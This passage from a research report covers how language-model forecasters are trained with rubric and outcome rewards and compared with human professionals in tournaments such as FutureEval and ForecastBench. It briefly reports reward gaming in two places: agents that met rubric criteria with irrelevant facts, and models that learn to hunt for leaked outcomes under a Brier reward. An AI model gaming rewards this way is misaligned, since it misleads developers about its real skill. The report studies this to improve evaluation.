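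The benefits are not reliable even in people. Another study found no effect, as its title states (*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*). Having to explain a judgment is also weaker feedback than a grade for each part of it, so these experiments are only a rough guide to how a rubric affects a model.

### Whether sound reasoning goes with right answers

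*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun et al., 2026) measured reasoning by comparing it with what happened later. Its benchmark has 345 resolved questions. For each one, a language model used articles published up to the resolution date to build a graph of the events that led to the outcome. The forecasting agents had access only to articles from before a simulated forecast date. Some also built graphs of the events they identified as important.

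The reasoning score is the share of the five most important events, identified later, that appear in the agent's graph. The evidence score is the share of the agent's sources that were also used to explain the outcome. The table compares right and wrong forecasts by six models on up to 120 questions.

| Agent | Measure | Right forecasts | Wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, no search | Key events found | 5.1% | 4.7% |
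| Search, no graph | Relevant sources | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Search and graph | Key events found | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| Search and graph | Relevant sources | 62.6% | 48.0% |

Right and wrong forecasts hardly differed except when agents both searched and drew graphs. DeepSeek V4 Flash's wrong forecasts even cited more relevant sources than its right ones. Chi and colleagues conclude that agents can find the right evidence and still fail to turn it into a good probability.

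Agents that searched were right 68.8% of the time without drawing a graph and 64.4% of the time when they drew one. All six models were less accurate with the graph. Rewarding elaborate causal reasoning might therefore improve the reasoning score and make the forecasts worse.

These measures also reintroduce luck. If a forecaster gives a bill a 70% chance of passing for good reasons and the bill fails, the graph drawn afterwards will contain the events that made it fail, and the forecaster's reasons may earn no credit. Some of the link between good reasoning and right answers is therefore built into the measure. The reference graphs also contain errors. Human reviewers accepted 68% of the events they checked and rejected 23% for factual errors such as wrong dates or mismatched sources. A rubric that grades only what the forecaster could have known avoids hindsight, but its standards can't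 be checked against later evidence.

### Rewarding both

Developers could reward both the reasoning and the outcome, but it matters whether the reasoning grade also covers the probability. Ye and colleagues add a small reward for correct formatting to AlphaBet's Brier reward. They show that this does not change which forecast is best, as long as no outcomes leak into the evidence. Any correctly formatted probability can earn the full formatting reward, so the agent cannot earn more of it by reporting a probability other than its best estimate.

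A grade for the probability is different. Suppose the true probability is q, the grader considers m the most reasonable forecast, and the reward is

−(p − o)² − λ(p − m)²,

where λ is the weight of the grade. The expected reward is highest at

p = (q + λm) / (1 + λ).

If q is 70%, m is 50% and λ is 0.5, the best forecast is about 63%. If the reward is the grade alone, the best forecast is 50%. To keep the reward proper, developers could grade only the search and the handling of sources, and score the probability with the Brier score alone.

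Experiments on other tasks suggest that a moderate weight for the grade works best. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), adding a rubric reward to a reward for right answers improved performance at every weight tested, but the benefit shrank when the weight was too large. Rubrics from a weaker model worked less well. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trained search agents on factual questions and added the rubric reward only when the answer was right. When the rubric no longer required the pieces of evidence to connect, the agents learned to collect facts that met individual criteria but had nothing to do with the answer.

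The second method does not carry over well to forecasting, because a forecast of 70% is not right or wrong in the way a factual answer is. If developers graded the reasoning only when the more likely outcome occurred, a careful forecast of 70% would get no credit for its reasoning 30% of the time, which is the problem process feedback is meant to solve.

Another way to combine them is to use hindsight to write better examples. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) trains a model on past company mergers with known outcomes. The developers use what happened later to shape both the target probabilities and the written reports that the model learns to imitate, but the model sees only information from before the forecast date. Over many deals, the model could learn from these reports which warning signs matter, but it could also become overconfident if each report stresses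 the signs that happened to fit the outcome.

Researchers disagree about whether grades should be the reward at all. *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains agents on outcomes, objects that the rubric rewards in Echo, a forecasting system from the company UniPat AI, add a step between what training rewards and what developers want. They do, but outcome rewards are noisy and delayed, and no published experiment with language-model forecasters seems to have compared the two directly. A good first experiment could start with DeepForecaster after its imitation training, train it on the same 680 questions with grades, with Brier scores, and with both, and then compare reliability and resolution separately.

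Researchers could also use outcomes to improve the grader. All 680 questions resolved after training, so they could check which of the 15 criteria correlate with better Brier scores and give those criteria more weight. If squared errors have a standard deviation of about 0.2, 680 questions would be enough to detect a correlation in which a typical difference in a criterion's score corresponds to a difference of about 0.015 in Brier score. Detecting smaller differences, or separating criteria that usually rise and fall together, would require more questions.

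## What forecasting tournaments show

Most of the experiments described so far tested models on questions that had already resolved. In live tournaments, models forecast events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, and in some, skilled human forecasters answer the same questions. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems in these tournaments were about as accurate as the best people. The results are much less informative about which kind of feedback helped, because entrants combine many methods and rarely test them separately.

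### Bots against professionals in FutureEval

Since 2024, Metaculus has run a series of tournaments, now called FutureEval, for language-model forecasters that submit their forecasts automatically ("bots"). In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), whom Metaculus selects for their track records, also answered 99 of those questions. According to Metaculus, the Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half and could not see what the Pros had said.

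The main comparison is between two teams. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the bot team gave probability b to what actually happened and the Pros gave it h, the bot team's score is

100 · ln(b/h).

A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. At −20, when the Pros gave the actual outcome a 70% probability, the bots typically gave it 57%. At −1.25, the bots typically gave it 69%.

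| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports a p-value of 0.935, and the interval is derived from that value. The improvement between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck, but the change from spring to summer could easily be. The summer result is also compatible with a moderate lead for either side.

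The Pros still had an edge as individuals. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. In spring, the bot team trailed on yes/no questions (−2.51) and led on numeric ones (3.47), although these subsets are small.

### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cups

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and its "dataset" questions come from time series such as economic statistics. In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

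The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. A system from Cassi AI led the main leaderboard among AI entries and ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. A one-sided test for a difference in overall accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

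The superforecasters had last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so they and the new systems answered different questions. The comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that the institute says becomes less reliable over time, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data series, and that systems may be copying market prices, since GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the earlier experiments with market prices suggest that copying is a real concern.

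Parity on ordinary questions may not extend to other kinds. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test the institute ran about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

In the Metaculus Cups, bots compete directly with the platform's human forecasters. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 cup, behind two people. Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that luck plays a large role when there are only about fifty questions. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the cups to exhibition matches. Participants also gain points through persistence,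 by updating often and answering every question. In an earlier cup with 42 questions, a single question moved one of Metaculus's own bots from 34th to 25th place among 617 participants.

### Calibration was not what separated bots from professionals

Metaculus's analysis of the fourth quarter of 2024 best shows what the bots lacked. The bot "team" that season was a single bot, pgodzinai, because adding others did not improve its score. Using calibration curves, Metaculus found that both this bot and the Pros were well calibrated. But the bot was worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Its average forecast was 26 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that did not, compared with 44 points for the Pros.

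For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, this difference equals Murphy and Epstein's skill measure, the share of a base-rate forecaster's error that the forecaster removes. If both were perfectly calibrated, the Pros would have removed 44% of that error and the bot 26%. Since about a third of questions resolved yes, the gap would be about 0.04 in Brier score, and recalibration could not have closed it. But the calibration curves grouped forecasts on about a hundred questions into only five bins, so they could have missed moderate miscalibration. The bot's models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are two years old.

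At least some of the gap came from worse information. The bot pgodzinai gave a 3% probability that Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year, based on a company value of $1.2 trillion instead of $3.6 trillion. The Pros had the right figure and gave a probability of 72%. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot outscored the Pros by 124 points on this question with a forecast based on a factual error.

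The prompt for the bot pgodzinai told its models that they had been overconfident and that 35% of Metaculus questions resolve yes. This information may have contributed to the bot's good calibration, but the bot also averaged several forecasts after dropping the two most extreme, and it forecast related questions together to keep their probabilities consistent.

### What leading entrants report

Few entrants in Metaculus's surveys used models trained for forecasting. Of the 13 successful entrants surveyed after the fourth quarter of 2024, one had fine-tuned a model. Of the ten prize winners who responded the next season, one used a fine-tuned model to forecast, three adjusted their forecasts using a past calibration curve, and five kept their forecasts between a minimum and maximum. All ten combined several forecasts. After the second quarter of 2025, three of 19 respondents said they had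 used fine-tuning in development, but only one used a fine-tuned model to forecast.

Research and ensembles come up much more often. GreeneiBot2, which won in spring 2026, searches several news and web services in parallel, reads screenshots of the pages that will settle each question, and combines several runs. Metaculus's *FutureEval*, a summary of earlier results, reports that winners used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for other entrants. Most winners also recalibrated their forecasts in some way.

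Entrants disagree about whether correcting a model's forecasts is worthwhile. One wrote in early 2025 that trimming forecasts was still underrated. Another doubted that manual calibration helped and suspected that it could hurt as models improved, which is a risk when an old correction is applied to a new model.

Entrants can also draw the wrong lesson from past results. One noticed that its bot had done badly when it predicted yes, so it stopped submitting those forecasts. It fell behind bots that answered the questions, but would have stayed competitive if it had lowered its probabilities instead. Another tuned its mix of models on questions that resolved early and reported that this did not work. This may be because questions about whether something will happen by a deadline usually resolve early only if it happens, so early results overrepresent yes.

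After the spring 2026 season, Metaculus used 58 survey responses to test whether 33 features of bots correlated with their scores. Four had p-values below 0.05, but chance alone would produce one or two, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The strongest correlation (0.42) was with using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast.

### Why rankings cannot isolate a kind of feedback

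Entrants choose their own methods and can change their bots during a season. A team with the skill and money to train a model may also have better search tools, so its rank doesn't show the effect of training alone.

The underlying models change as well. Metaculus has kept one simple GPT-4o bot nearly unchanged as a reference. It came 4th in the third quarter of 2024, then 17th, 44th and finally 82nd of 96, as bots with newer models entered. The large improvement between 2025 and 2026 could therefore have happened without any change in how developers used feedback. Metaculus did not compare bots with Pros in fall 2025, so the results do not show when in that period the gap closed.

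Combining forecasts makes it even harder to see what each forecaster contributes. In spring 2026, the best bot scored −4.51 against the Pros on its own, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the top ten. A trained model could help such a team mainly by making different errors from the other members, as Mantic's apparently did in its ensemble.

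Metaculus's own bots come closest to a controlled experiment. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same prompt, varying the model and sometimes the search method. In eight pairs that differed only in how much the model reasoned, the version that reasoned more scored higher every time. Metaculus could use the same setup to compare kinds of feedback, for example by entering one model with and without a recalibration formula, or with and without measurements of how well each cue predicts outcomes.

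### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose two forecasters differ by 0.01 in their true Brier scores. On a single question, the difference between their squared errors varies much more than that. If this paired difference has a standard deviation s, the number of independent questions needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / 0.01² ≈ 78,400 · s².

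| Standard deviation of the paired difference | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 780 |
| 0.2 | about 3,140 |
| 0.3 | about 7,060 |

The 0.2 in the middle row is the value assumed earlier for comparing models, and Metaculus's intervals provide a rough check on it. They imply that the bot team's score against the Pros had a standard deviation of about 42 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and 18 in spring 2026. On yes/no questions, a difference in Brier score is at most half the difference in logarithmic score, so in Brier score these standard deviations are at most about 0.2 and 0.1. Individual bots probably differ from each other more than two team medians do.

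With a standard deviation of 0.2, a season of 99 shared questions is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.056 or more. Most of the gains from outcome training reported earlier were smaller. Detecting the advantage that outcome training might still have over recalibration alone (0.007 to 0.010 in the five-reward comparison) would take at least 3,000 questions.

Correlated questions make this worse. If the 3,140 questions came in groups of ten about the same election or company, and the paired differences within a group correlated at 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 850 independent questions. Metaculus gives related questions less weight in its bot tournaments for this reason.

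### How tests on past questions flatter a model

Developers can quickly collect thousands of questions that have already resolved, but testing on them can make a forecaster look better than it is. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens.

The most obvious problem is that the outcome can leak to the model. The model may have seen it in training, especially if its training data extends past the official cutoff date. A search tool can also return a page that has an old date but has since been edited. Even an unedited page can hint at the outcome if the search engine ranks it highly only because of what happened later. Tao and colleagues' test of date filters, described earlier, shows how severe this leakage can be.

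The choice of questions can leak information too. Suppose a developer in 2026 collects resolved questions about whether various laws will pass by 2030. All of them must have resolved yes, since a no would not be known until 2030. A model trained on such questions could learn to predict yes and would do well on a test set collected the same way, but fail on new questions.

When the outcomes in a test set are correlated, an overconfident forecaster can rank first by luck. If half of the questions depend on who won one election, a forecaster that was recklessly confident about the winner has a good chance of coming first. A proper scoring rule does not prevent this, because honest probabilities maximize a forecaster's expected score but not necessarily its chance of finishing first. A developer who tests many versions of a model and keeps the best one can therefore unintentionally select a version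 that was overconfident and lucky.

Leaks are a particular danger for trained models. If searches during training sometimes return the outcome, a reward based on the Brier score trains the model to look for such pages and trust them completely. The model then appears to have learned to forecast, even on a test that uses the same leaky search tool. A related problem arises when training questions resolve later than the test questions, as in the Mantic study.

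Careful design can reduce these risks. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark also used to test AlphaBet, lets models search a fixed archive of 18.8 million news articles instead of the live web. It dates each article by its publication or modification record or, if neither is available, by when the archive collected it. It also ends forecasting two days before a question closes, screens for leaked outcomes, and uses test events that began after all the training events had closed.

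All 12 models tested did worse than the historical market prices. The best model had a Brier score of 0.546 on a 0-to-2 scale, against 0.498 for the market. The selection of questions may even have favored the models, because it removed events for which market prices already gave the correct outcome a probability near 1. If it kept events for which prices gave a wrong outcome a probability near 1, the market's score looks worse than it should.

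Live testing prevents leaked outcomes, which is why Metaculus built its tournaments around questions whose answers weren't yet known. It doesn't remove the effects of luck, correlated questions or copying from markets. It is also slow, and a live season can't be rerun later under the same conditions with a new model. DeepForecaster's score on its own selection of ForecastBench questions doesn't show how it would rank against superforecasters.

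### Trained forecasters on live questions

A few forecasters have results on both past and live questions. The model from *Future-as-Label*, which Lightning Rod Labs calls Foresight-32B, improved with training on past Metaculus questions, as described earlier. It has also ranked first on live sports questions in Prophet Arena. The live result is encouraging because leaked outcomes cannot explain it, but sports are only one of the subjects the model trained on.

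Lightning Rod's bot was also on the ten-bot team that lost to the Pros by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. One entrant that season said its approach relied heavily on training with outcomes and linked to the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues. The survey results do not show which model made that entrant's forecasts.

Mantic's bot came third in early 2025 using OpenAI's o3-mini, and the company said then that it planned to switch to its own models. The bot came fourth in spring 2026, but Metaculus does not report whether it used the model from Mantic's training study. On ForecastBench, three entries from the company Torchcast led the July 2026 preliminary ranking, which covers only dataset questions. The entries combine commercial models with ones Torchcast trained, so their rank does not show what the trained models contributed.

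AIA Forecaster, which its developers recalibrated rather than trained, scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. It scored 0.100 on 64 live market questions, but those may have been easier, and the developers considered 64 too few to distinguish the system's performance from the market's.

A tournament would have to include the trained and untrained versions of the same model, with the same prompt and research, to measure what training adds. About 350 independent questions would be enough to detect an improvement of 0.03 in Brier score, which is typical of the training studies, if the standard deviation of the paired score differences is 0.2. Metaculus's bots answered slightly fewer questions than that in spring 2026.
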